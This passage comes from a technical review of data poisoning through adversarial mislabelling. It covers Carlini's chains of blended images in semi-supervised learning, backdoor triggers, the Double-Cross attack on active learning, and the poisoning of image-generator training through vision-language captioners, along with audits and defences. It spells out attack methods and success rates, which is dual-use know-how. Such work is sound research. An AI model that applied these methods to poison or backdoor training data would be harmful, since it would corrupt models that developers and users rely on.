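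All these errors occurred without an attacker. Whether an agreement check catches adversarial examples depends on whether they also fool the second model. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altered images that make moderation models flag safe content as unsafe. The attack succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model it was made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on other models, which used different vision encoders. At the lower rates, a second model would agree with about 6 to 30 of the 800 planted labels in the invented example.

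Attacks designed to transfer between models do better. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used one openly available model to make images that degraded the captions of both Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o in about two thirds of cases. An attack counted as successful if the caption's match to the picture fell below a set threshold, so two models could both write bad captions and still disagree, which would alert the developer.

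The developer gets no such warning if the models all make the mistake the attacker chose. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its full method reached the chosen target on 89.4%, 94.7% and 96.4% of images for three vision-language models. If all three received the same images, at least 80.5% of those images fooled all of them. Agreement is useful when the models have different weaknesses, but models with different names may share the same ones. Averaging the models' predictions doesn't remove a shared weakness, as the ensemble of twelve maxout networks showed.

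### Random audits by people

A person who saw a planted picture next to its label would usually notice that a minibus was really an ambulance. The difficulty is that people check so few pictures. If reviewers check 1,000 images drawn at random from the million in the invented example, the probability that they see at least one of the attacker's is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

This includes the 200 attacker images that didn't get the chosen label. The reviewers have a 55% chance of seeing at least one of the 800 that did, and would need to check about 3,700 images to raise that to 95%. On average, they would find 0.8 planted labels among about 30 ordinary errors. A reviewer who found one would probably correct it and move on, because a single ambulance labelled "minibus" looks like any other mistake.

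An audit works much better if reviewers sample each label separately. In a random sample of ten images labelled "minibus", about three would be ambulances, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 97%. Checking ten images per label would take 5,000 checks. An attacker could evade this audit by choosing a label with more images. If a label has 100,000 images, 800 planted ones make up less than 1% of them, but could still outnumber the correct images of some rare object.

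If reviewers look only at low-confidence labels, they will never see a planted image whose label has high confidence. Obadinma and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on a model's decision when its confidence was high, so showing reviewers the score could make them less critical. Even careful reviewers may miss a wrong label if the classes are hard to tell apart, such as two breeds of dog.

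### Overall accuracy

Measuring overall accuracy is a good way to detect attacks that cause many errors. If the attacker in the invented example supplied 5% of the images and succeeded with 80% of them, label accuracy would fall from 97% to about 93%. Hand-checking a sample of 1,000 labels would normally reveal the drop.

A fall of 0.08 points is far harder to detect. In a sample of 1,000 labels, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.5 points. People would have to check around 180,000 labels for a fall of 0.08 points to be twice the typical chance variation. The labeller's accuracy on a separate, trusted test set won't change at all, because the attacker's pictures are not in that set.

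Testing the downstream model can also miss deliberate errors. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoning that targets one group within a large data set. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines a version in which the attacker changes labels to reduce accuracy on a chosen group while reducing it as little as possible elsewhere. These attackers can change labels directly, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples would have to fool the labeller into making the changes. If the downstream model then misclassified every ambulance, its overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers from all 500 classes would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

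Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal that failure, provided the test labels are correct. It might miss a failure on yellow ambulances if they are a small part of the class. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, no defence against subpopulation attacks is possible.

### When the labels are the product

People or software act on some labels directly instead of using them to train another model. A moderation system, for example, may remove a picture as soon as a model flags it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* suggests that a service might use false alarms of this kind to disrupt a competitor. The number of harmful decisions is then roughly the number of wrong labels, even if no other model learns from them.

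*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) made adversarial examples for each of eight models and tested each set on the other models under physical conditions. No model was completely robust to examples made for another. However, the paper measures transfer as one minus the tested model's accuracy, so it also counts mistakes the model would have made anyway.

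*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably between items, from systematic errors, which push labels in a consistent direction. Suppose that 20% of posts from each of two groups are hostile, but a labeller wrongly marks another 5% of one group's posts as hostile. A researcher would find a 5-point difference that doesn't exist, and labelling more posts in the same way would make it look more certain. The cause could be the labeller's own bias or someone deliberately altering one group's posts.

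When a downstream model is trained on the labels, the harm depends on what it learns from them. Researchers have tested this with poisoned pseudo-labels and captions.

### Test data that hide a bad model

An attacker can also make a bad model look good. Hypocritical examples are images that a model would normally misclassify but that someone has altered slightly so that it classifies them correctly. Tao, Feng and colleagues, in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, made them with PGD, but lowered the loss for the correct class instead of raising it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 data of different quality and allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel:

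| Training data | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on altered test images |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 8.5% | 82.6% |
| Images replaced with noise | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Labels replaced with random ones | 9.8% | 100% |
| Images altered to poison the training | 11.1% | 100% |
| Correct images and labels | 94.4% | 100% |

A network trained on random labels did no better than guessing on the original test images, but got a perfect score on the altered ones. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the alteration, because every picture has the correct label. Testing would normally reveal poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy, but Tao and colleagues point out that hypocritical test images could hide it.

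Adversarial training reduced the effect but did not remove it. A network trained this way scored 84.1% on clean images and 96.9% on altered ones, so the attack hid about four fifths of the network's mistakes.

The attacker also has to control much of the test set. If the true accuracy is $a$, and someone alters a random share $p$ of the test images so that the model gets all of them right, the measured accuracy is

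$$a + p\,(1 - a)$$

Altering 5% of the images would raise a score only from 80% to 81%. To raise the random-label network from 9.8% to 90%, the attacker would have to alter about 89% of the images. A small test for one rare class would be easier to corrupt. The attack used the weights of the model under test, and Tao and colleagues left the question of whether it transfers to unknown models for future work. They argue that outsiders could reach test images collected from the web, but did not try this on a real collection.

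Mistakes could also go unnoticed when a machine labels the test data. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. If the same labeller calls yellow ambulances minibuses in both the training and test images, a downstream model that learns this error could be marked correct for repeating it.

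### What the attack needs

The attack works only if outsiders can add pictures to the collection. This is plausible for data gathered from the public web, but much less so for a hospital's own scans or photographs taken by a company's staff. The attacker also needs a way to mislead the labeller, either by using its weights or by making examples that transfer to it. If the developer uses a captioner with public weights, the attacker can use those weights directly.

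The alteration must still work after the pipeline has processed the picture. Khanmohammadi and colleagues saved their attacked pictures as ordinary 8-bit images and confirmed that the attack remained effective. JPEG compression at quality 50 weakened the attack without stopping it, cutting the range over which they could move the model's confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. Resizing could also weaken an alteration, because shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels. An attacker who knows how the pipeline processes pictures can look for alterations that withstand that processing.

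Finally, the wrong labels must go unnoticed until someone uses them. This is most likely for rare objects in large collections, where reviewers seldom see the affected pictures and the test set may contain hardly any examples.

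## Experiments on models that label their own training data

In semi-supervised learning, the labeller and the downstream model are the same network. It trains on its own pseudo-labels, so a wrong one can influence its later guesses. Researchers have run controlled poisoning experiments in this setting, where the attacker can usually add images to the unlabelled data but cannot change the hand-made labels.

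### How a network trains on its own guesses

FixMatch, the method that appears in most of these experiments, makes two altered copies of every unlabelled image $u$. The weak copy $w(u)$ differs from the original only by a flip or a small shift, while the strong copy $s(u)$ may have distorted colours or a missing patch. If the network's confidence in its label for the weak copy reaches a cut-off $\tau$, it trains to give the strong copy that pseudo-label, $\hat{y}$. With a hand-labelled set $L$ and an unlabelled set $U$, the total loss is

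$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{(x,y)\in L} H\big(y, f(x)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} \mathbb{1}\big[\max_k f_k(w(u)) \ge \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat{y}, f(s(u))\big)$$

Here $H$ is the logarithmic loss, $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unlabelled images, and the bracket is 1 if the guess passes the cut-off and 0 otherwise.

Early in training, few guesses pass. The network learns from the hand-labelled images, becomes confident about unlabelled images that resemble them, trains on those, and then becomes confident about images that resemble the new ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) cites an accuracy of 94.93% for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with only 250 hand-labelled images. But the same process can also spread a label to images it doesn't fit.

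### A chain of blended images

The attacker in Carlini's experiments wants the trained network to assign a chosen wrong label $y^*$ to one chosen image $x^*$. The attacker knows the type of network, the training method and some of the hand-labelled images, and may add images to the unlabelled set as long as they make up less than 1% of it.

The attacker starts from a hand-labelled image $x'$ that really does belong to the class $y^*$. The poison consists of $x'$, $x^*$ and a series of blends between them:

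$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If a pixel has a grey level of 40 in $x'$ and 200 in $x^*$, its level is 80 in the blend with $\alpha = 0.25$. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 0.1% allows about 50 images for the whole chain, so each image differs only slightly from the next.

The network soon learns the correct label of $x'$, because a person supplied it. It then gives the same label to the first blend, which looks almost identical to $x'$. Once its confidence in that label is high enough, the network trains on it and extends the label to the next blend. If this continues to the end of the chain, the network labels $x^*$ as $y^*$, although nobody altered $x^*$ or supplied a wrong label.

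To check that labels spread this way, Carlini recorded the network's predictions after every epoch (one pass through the data). In the FixMatch run he shows, every poisoned image started with a probability of about 10% for $y^*$, as expected with ten classes. The network recognised $x'$ after about ten epochs, then the blend at $\alpha = 0.25$, and $x^*$ began to take the wrong label around epoch 80. Failed attacks also fit this explanation, because the label typically got as far as $\alpha = 0.9$ and stopped when the chain had too few images near $x^*$.

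### How often the attack worked

Carlini tested three recent training methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (a collection designed for semi-supervised learning). CIFAR-10 and SVHN had 40 hand-labelled images each, and STL-10 had 1,000. The poisoned networks kept their normal accuracy on other images. The table gives the number of successes in eight trials at three poisoning rates. UDA has no STL-10 results because its developers had not shown that it worked there.

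| Data set | Method | 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | UDA | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SVHN | UDA | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SVHN | FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| STL-10 | MixMatch | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| STL-10 | FixMatch | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The average success rate was 67% with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. Since each trial required training a new network, Carlini ran only eight per setting. One FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10.

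Each figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight trials. For seven successes out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 47% to 99.7%. A method with a true rate of 67% would succeed at least seven times in about a fifth of such experiments. One setting, MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and 0.1% poisoning, appears twice in the paper, with four successes in one table and six in another. On SVHN, the text also gives 20 successes out of 24 for FixMatch and 15 for MixMatch, but the table adds up to 22 and 14.

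The averages are more reliable, but less so than averages over 64 independent trials would be, because Carlini reused the same randomly chosen image pairs within each table. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but an unusually easy set of pairs would raise every figure in the table.

The attack's success varies greatly between image pairs. In a larger experiment, Carlini trained 1,600 networks with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, one for each pairing of 40 source images with 40 target images. To save time, he removed half of the unlabelled images and trained for a quarter of the usual number of epochs. The attack succeeded in 51% of these runs. The rate was 85% when the attacker wanted the label "bird" or "cat" and 25% for "horse". Some source images worked against nearly every target, and some target images almost never took the chosen label. Carlini found no explanation for these differences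 and no way to predict a good source image without training a network.

These results are strong evidence that a very small amount of unlabelled data can change a chosen prediction, but much weaker evidence of how likely an attack on a particular image is to succeed.

### Better training methods, more labels

Carlini compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 hand-labelled images and 0.2% of the unlabelled data poisoned. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three recent methods. It rarely succeeded against the four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy. It never succeeded against Mean Teacher, one of those four.

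Because the older methods differ from the recent ones in more than accuracy, Carlini reduced the recent methods' accuracy to between 70% and 80% by using a slightly smaller network and fewer training steps. The attack then succeeded less often. He concludes that better methods extract more from unlabelled data and so are also easier to poison. But shorter training also leaves less time for the wrong label to spread along the chain, which took about 80 epochs in the run he recorded. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of accuracy. He also acknowledges that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit the recent methods, but thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

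More hand labels also make a network more accurate, but they often made it harder to poison. The table gives successes out of eight with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels | SVHN, 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

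Carlini's explanation is that a network with more hand-labelled examples has less to infer. The benefit is clear only for MixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-10. A hundred times as many labels made no difference to FixMatch, the most accurate of the three methods.

### Attackers who know less

An attacker may not know any of the hand-labelled images, so Carlini first tried starting the chain of blended images from an arbitrary image of the desired class. The network usually gave both ends the same label, but that label was often wrong for both. This happened when the network became confident in a label for a blend in the middle before it had learned to classify either end, and that label then spread in both directions.

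Carlini connected the starting image to other images by further chains, so that the network would be more likely to label it correctly. With 1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, the attack gave the target the chosen label in 24 of 48 trials on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the network misclassified the target in all 48. An attacker who only wants the target misclassified therefore needs to know much less about the hand-labelled data.

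Blended photographs look like double exposures, so a reviewer would probably discard them. Carlini also built chains with a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that can gradually turn one picture into another without overlaying them. This version succeeded in 9 of 10 trials on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the unlabelled data poisoned.

### Where adversarial examples come in

The blends are not adversarial examples, because a half-and-half blend of a bird and a truck has no clear correct label. The attacker also makes them without using gradients, and doesn't alter the picture that the network eventually misclassifies.

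Carlini points out that a network usually gives nearly identical images the same label. The chain of blended images depends on this behaviour, while adversarial examples are exceptions to it.

One variant does start from an adversarial example. Developers often fine-tune a network, which means they take one that someone has already trained and continue training it on new data. An attacker who knows the starting weights can search, as Szegedy's group did, for the smallest change to $x^*$ that makes the initial network label it $y^*$, and use the altered image as $x'$. The network mislabels $x'$ from the start, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for it to learn a hand-labelled image. A chain of blends then carries the wrong label from $x'$ back to the unaltered image $x^*$. The decision boundary barely has to move, because the two images are so close together.

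To test this variant, Carlini trained a network on half of the unlabelled data, gave its weights to the attacker and resumed training on the other half, with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, and the wrong label spread quickly. He calls it more effective than the basic attack. The speed supports this, but the success rate was no improvement on that of the basic attack, which had succeeded in 7 of 8 trials against FixMatch on CIFAR-10.

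A separate labeller whose weights no longer change gives $x^*$ the same label whatever else is in the collection, so a chain of blends can't spread a label through the collection, though the labeller can still mislabel an adversarial example. Carlini's main results therefore apply to networks that keep training on their own predictions, and they can't be used to estimate the damage from adversarial mislabelling in a pipeline that labels each picture once.

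### Looking for images that move together

A simple blend is easy to detect because it lies on a straight line between two other images in the collection. Carlini found such lines in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. Grouping similar images and removing the largest group also worked, but small shifts or colour changes could defeat a pixel-based comparison. The generated chains would not lie on straight lines.

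He therefore developed a defence that watches how predictions change during training. An ordinary image resembles many others, and they all influence its pseudo-label a little. A poisoned image takes its label mainly from its neighbours in the chain, so its predictions tend to repeat their changes one epoch later. Let $f_k(u)$ be the list of class probabilities for image $u$ after epoch $k$, and let $d_k(u) = f_{k+1}(u) - f_k(u)$ be the change over the next epoch. For two images $u$ and $v$ and $K$ recorded epochs, numbered from 0, the defence computes

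$$S(u,v) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-3} \big\|d_k(u) - d_{k+1}(v)\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \big\|f_{K-2}(u) - f_{K-1}(v)\big\|_2^2$$

A small $S$ means $v$ closely followed $u$. The defence averages $S$ over each image's five closest neighbours and removes images with very low averages.

In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% poisoning, clean images scored about 0.02 on average, while every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. When the attack worked, the defence separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every task Carlini tried. When an attack failed, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones.

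The developer has to train twice, once to collect the predictions and once without the suspicious images. Near-duplicates also get low scores, because the network's predictions for them are almost identical. Removing them did not harm accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a collection scraped from the web could contain many more near-duplicates. Carlini expects later attacks to defeat this defence, and his tests did not include an attacker trying to avoid it. Such an attacker might spread the influence over many ordinary images.

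He considered general defences against poisoning less useful. Fine-tuning on clean data requires a lot of it, which developers who use semi-supervised learning usually don't have. Training methods that limit the effect of any single example protect against only a handful of poisoned images.

### Training across many devices

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the weight changes to a central server. In the semi-supervised version, the server has a small labelled set, and the devices use the shared model to label their own images. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data*, describe an attack similar to Carlini's that uses Gaussian noise instead of blends. They report that changing 0.1% of the unlabelled data was enough to make the shared model misclassify a chosen image.

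This attacker controls some of the devices, and so has more power than one who can only upload pictures to the web. In two of the paper's attacks, the attacker changes the pseudo-labels directly or sends false weight updates to the server, so these attacks don't depend on fooling the labeller.

The server can compare what the devices send. Liu and colleagues propose accepting only devices whose accumulated weight changes point in a similar direction to those of the shared model, and giving more influence to devices whose models do well on a trusted test set. A developer who trains one network on scraped pictures can't copy this defence directly, because the pictures don't come with separate weight changes that the developer could use to identify a harmful source.

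### Backdoors and the guessed label

Carlini's attack changes the network's prediction for one image, whereas a backdoor makes a network assign the attacker's chosen class to any image that contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. In these experiments, the success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the network assigns to the chosen class once the trigger is added.

In 2021, Yan and colleagues proposed DeHiB, a backdoor attack that uses adversarial mislabelling. The attacker perturbs images of several classes so that the network assigns them all to the desired class, and adds the same trigger to each. The network should then learn to associate the trigger with that class.

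Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) retested DeHiB on CIFAR-10 in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, and it succeeded about 1% of the time against five training methods. The perturbed images did not get the intended pseudo-labels, and the researchers attributed this to the flips, crops and colour changes that semi-supervised training applies to every image. These changes are probably not the only reason, because the success rate was 11% to 36% when the attacker had the developer's hand-labelled images, even though those training methods alter images too. The attacker uses labelled images to train a substitute model, so poor transfer from a bad substitute could explain much of the failure.

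Shejwalkar and colleagues then designed an attack that needs no wrong labels. They took images that already belonged to the desired class and added a faint, repeating grid. The network labelled the images correctly and trained on them, but the grid was easier to learn than the objects. Cropping could not remove the grid because it covered the whole picture. With at most 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success rate exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations of data set and training method they tested. In the other four, it was between 50% and 57%.

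Checking the pseudo-labels would not expose these images, because the labels are correct. The network makes its errors later, when someone adds the grid to a picture of something else. On CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, the grid changed each pixel by at most 20 grey levels, so people could still recognise what the picture showed. The altered picture meets the definition of an adversarial example, but the attacker has trained the weakness into the network instead of searching for an existing one.

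Adding more poison did not always strengthen the attack. When it exceeded about 0.4% of the training data, some of the marked images received labels other than the desired one, and the network no longer learned to associate the grid with a single class. The attack also tended to work less well when the network was bad at recognising the desired class, which agrees with Carlini's finding that better labellers can be easier to poison.

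### How strong should the perturbation be?

Connor and Emanuele also placed a trigger on images of the desired class, but first perturbed them with PGD, the multi-step attack. This was meant to make the objects harder to recognise, so that the network would rely on the trigger. They trained with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and poisoned 1% of the data. They ran five trials at each perturbation strength, each with a different desired class.

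| Largest change per pixel | Average success rate | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7%, with large differences between classes | The labels are correct, but the network can often rely on the object |
| 8 grey levels | 93.6% | Most labels are correct, and some images are hard enough to make the trigger useful |
| 32 grey levels | Very low | The guessed labels scatter over many classes |

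In ordinary training with human labels, stronger perturbations kept improving the attack, because the label stayed the same however hard the picture was to recognise. When a network labels its own data, a perturbation can also change the label, so the most effective perturbations made the network less confident without usually changing its prediction. Similarly, blending in 40% of an image from another class worked consistently, but blending in 60% failed.

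Connor and Emanuele also improved an attack by strongly perturbing only a few of the images. With automobiles as the desired class, 475 unperturbed images and 25 strongly perturbed ones worked better than 500 unperturbed ones. Adding too many strongly perturbed images made the attack fail.

This is consistent with the failure of DeHiB, because DeHiB used perturbations to change the guessed label, while Connor and Emanuele needed most of the guesses to remain correct. They also made the perturbations with fully trained models, and they note that an attacker would rarely have enough labelled data to train such models. Blends require only a few images from each class.

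### A recent defence against triggers

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) combined three changes to training. The method blurred the images to weaken fine patterns. Early in training, the network learned which classes an unlabelled image probably did not belong to, instead of learning one guessed class. Later, the method blended unlabelled images with hand-labelled ones, so that any trigger appeared with many different labels.

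They report that the average success rate of backdoor attacks fell from 84.7% to 1.8%. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the success rate of the grid attack fell from 93.8% to 2.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.2% to 93.4%. Four defences from ordinary supervised training left the grid attack's success rate between 59.8% and 92.6%.

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the defence lowered accuracy under the grid attack from 71.1% to 65.4%, although Wang and colleagues claim in the abstract that it doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy. They acknowledge the loss later in the paper and attribute it partly to blurring small images. They chose the blur because the strongest known triggers consist of fine, repeating patterns, so a trigger made of broad, smooth shapes might survive it better. They tested the defence against five backdoor attacks but not against Carlini's chain, which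 has no trigger to remove.

### When people label the difficult images

In active learning, the model selects the images it is least certain about, the opposite of what a confidence filter does, and people label them for the next round of training. This should stop adversarial mislabelling, because people can still label adversarial examples correctly.

The Double-Cross attack gets round this by making correct human labels useful to the attacker. It uses a trained generator to produce a faint pattern that lowers the model's confidence without hiding what the picture shows. The attacker adds the pattern to images of the desired class. The model selects these images as difficult, people label them correctly, and the next round of training teaches the model to associate the pattern with the class. The attacker can later add a stronger version of the pattern to other pictures.

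On ImageNet, the attack poisoned less than 0.1% of the training data and made the model mislabel more than 90% of marked pictures. The average was lower on datasets with smaller images, at 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but training the generator could take up to about 520,000 queries, which a developer might notice or limit.

The designers also tested the human labelling step in June 2020, using their own model on Amazon's SageMaker labelling service. They mixed 210 marked images with 790 clean ones and collected three labels for each image from human workers. All the marked images passed the default selection rule, and 98.1% received the label the attacker wanted, which was also the correct label. Workers labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. The experiment shows that careful labelling does not stop this attack, although the designers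 measured the effect on the retrained model only in simulations.

SageMaker automatically labelled the images that its model was confident about and also used them in the next round of training. The designers noted that an attacker could try to make a pattern that produces the wrong label with high confidence, so that no person would see the image, but they did not test this.

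## Experiments on image captions written by models

Image generators are usually trained on captions from a separate model that has already been trained. Carlini's chains would not work on such a model, so the attacker has to fool the captioner on every picture. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They altered photographs, had models caption them, trained generators on the images and captions, and checked what the generators produced.

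### Which generators learn from model-written captions

Wu's group first read the documentation of 13 image generators released between October 2022 and October 2024:

| Generators | Pictures from the internet | Captions written by a model | Captioner's weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, SD2.1 | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| DALL-E 3, Imagen 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| PixArt-α, PixArt-Σ, Kolors, Hunyuan-DiT, SD3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
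| SANA | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| SDXL, Lumina-T2X, FLUX | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

All eight documented generators since DALL-E 3 used model-written captions, and six used a captioner that anyone can download. Before posting the pictures, an attacker would still have to guess which captioner a developer would use. The paper elsewhere names FLUX among the generators with model-written captions, although the survey found no documentation of FLUX's training data. The survey also didn't record how developers filter or check their pictures, which matters as much for the attack as where the captions come from.

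### Why a new caption can repair one error and create another

Recaptioning pictures with a model defeats the oldest form of this attack, which attaches wrong captions to ordinary pictures. For example, if someone posts a photograph of a statue with the caption "a cat on a lawn", a generator trained on captions from the web learns something false from the pair. A model that recaptions the picture describes a statue, and its description replaces the wrong caption.

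Having a model write the captions doesn't defeat *Nightshade* (2023), an attack that hides features of a statue in a picture of a cat and relies on the correct caption, "cat". But the attacker needs to know how the image generator represents pictures, and Wu's group expects a perturbation made for one generator to have little effect on others.

In adversarial mislabelling, an attacker perturbs a picture of a statue so that the captioner describes a cat. The captioner pairs the picture with a wrong caption, even if its caption on the web was correct. The attacker needs no knowledge of the generator, and the same pictures can harm every developer who uses that captioner.

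### How the attack changes a caption

A captioner contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called its representation, and a language model, which writes the caption from those numbers. If two pictures have nearly the same representation, they get similar captions. The attacker takes a photograph of a statue, $x_s$, and one of a cat, $x_c$, and looks for the perturbation $r$ that solves

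$$\min_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{Dist}\big(\phi(x_s + r),\ \phi(x_c)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder. The search takes many small steps, much like PGD, but it lowers the distance between two representations instead of raising the loss for a label. Wu's group adopted this method from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues. They set epsilon to 16 grey levels and worked with pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

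The default instruction to the captioner was to describe the picture in at most twenty words. Four other instructions asking for different amounts of detail made almost no difference, probably because the attack never uses the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that current models are still vulnerable to attacks on the image encoder alone.

This limit is about sixteen times the change that made GoogLeNet mistake the panda for a gibbon, which was about one grey level per pixel. Wu and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, but they measured picture quality with an automatic aesthetics score. A filter based on that score removed 6% of the altered pictures when set to remove 5% of ordinary ones. The filter therefore offers almost no protection against the attack, but this result does not show that people would overlook the changes.

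### Fooling three captioners

The group attacked LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, three open models that developers have used to caption training data. The photographs came from LAION-Aesthetics and Photo-Concept-Bucket, which each contain more than 500,000 pictures. For each collection, the group chose 25 pairs of concepts, such as cat and statue, from the 100 most common. They used only pictures that CLIP assigned to their concept with more than 99% confidence, so the subjects were probably clearer than in a typical picture from the web.

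An attack on a statue picture counted as successful if the caption mentioned a cat, did not mention a statue, and, according to CLIP, matched the cat photograph better than the statue photograph. Averaged over the captioners, the attack succeeded on 72% of the LAION-Aesthetics pictures and 91% of the Photo-Concept-Bucket pictures. Wu and colleagues suggest that LAION-Aesthetics was harder to attack because many of its pictures show a single object on an empty background, which leaves less detail to hide a perturbation in.

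The wrong captions were specific. On average, they matched the cat photograph at least 92% as well as its own caption did, and were about as long as captions of unaltered pictures. A filter that looks for vague or badly written captions would therefore miss them. With epsilon at 2 grey levels, the match on CogVLM fell to 60%. Raising epsilon above 16 increased the success rate only slightly.

### What the generators drew

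The generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt. Wu's group fine-tuned SD2.1 on 12,500 captioned pictures. A quarter of these (3,125) were poisoned, with 125 altered pictures for each of 25 concepts. The group used only altered pictures that had already fooled the captioner. At a success rate of 72%, an attacker would have to place about 174 pictures per concept to get 125 wrong captions. At 91%, the attacker would need about 137.

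To measure the damage, the group generated ten pictures per poisoned concept with each generator and used CLIP to classify them among 100 concepts. The poison success rate is the share of pictures that CLIP did not assign to the requested concept. It was about 9% for an unpoisoned SD2.1. In the table, "plain wrong captions" means unaltered pictures with captions that the group changed by hand.

| Generator | Picture collection | Captioner | Success with altered pictures | Success with plain wrong captions |
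|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD2.1 | LAION-Aesthetics | LLaVA | 92% | 88% |
| SD2.1 | LAION-Aesthetics | BLIP-3 | 92% | 83% |
| SD2.1 | LAION-Aesthetics | CogVLM | 88% | 87% |
| SD2.1 | Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 90% | 86% |
| SD2.1 | Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 98% | 92% |
| SD2.1 | Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 99% | 100% |

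The paper's headline range of 94% to 99% comes from the last three rows, which use the pictures and captioner the group considered best. The results are also high in the other rows, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice.

The success rate counts any picture that doesn't show what the prompt asked for, so if the prompt is "cow", a sunflower and a shapeless blur both count. Wu and colleagues show examples in which the generator drew the attacker's chosen object and say that this happened often, but the rate doesn't measure how often. They used only CLIP to judge the pictures, whereas *Nightshade* also had people inspect them. The rate also covers only the poisoned concepts, so it doesn't show whether the attack was precise or made the generator worse at drawing everything.

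Fewer altered pictures also did a lot of damage:

| Altered pictures per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison success rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

These small numbers were partly due to the training schedule. The group trained every model for 5,000 steps, and SD2.1 used 256 pictures per step. It therefore processed 1.28 million pictures in total, going through each of the 12,500 in the dataset about a hundred times.

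### Training from scratch and training at scale

Fine-tuning starts from a generator that has already learned the concepts. To test training from scratch, Wu's group trained SD1.5 on about 500,000 pictures captioned by LLaVA. The set included 500 poisoned pictures for each of 25 concepts, or 2.5% of the total. After about five passes through the set, the poison success rate was 97%.

The from-scratch experiment has no control, although it looks like stronger evidence than the fine-tuning results. The run took ten days on one graphics processor, so the group trained only one generator this way and had no clean one to compare it with. The 9% baseline comes from SD2.1, which was originally trained for far longer. A generator trained on half a million pictures, five times each, may draw many concepts badly even if every caption is correct. The experiment also used a different generator from the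 fine-tuning tests and four times as many altered pictures per concept, so the results don't establish whether training from scratch makes a model easier or harder to poison.

Companies train on far more data. According to *Nightshade*, the pretrained generators it attacked had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures. Wu's fine-tuning results suggest that a small poisoned set can override earlier learning if the model trains on it last and it makes up much of the new data. They don't show what would happen if a developer mixed 125 altered pictures with hundreds of thousands of correctly captioned pictures of cats.

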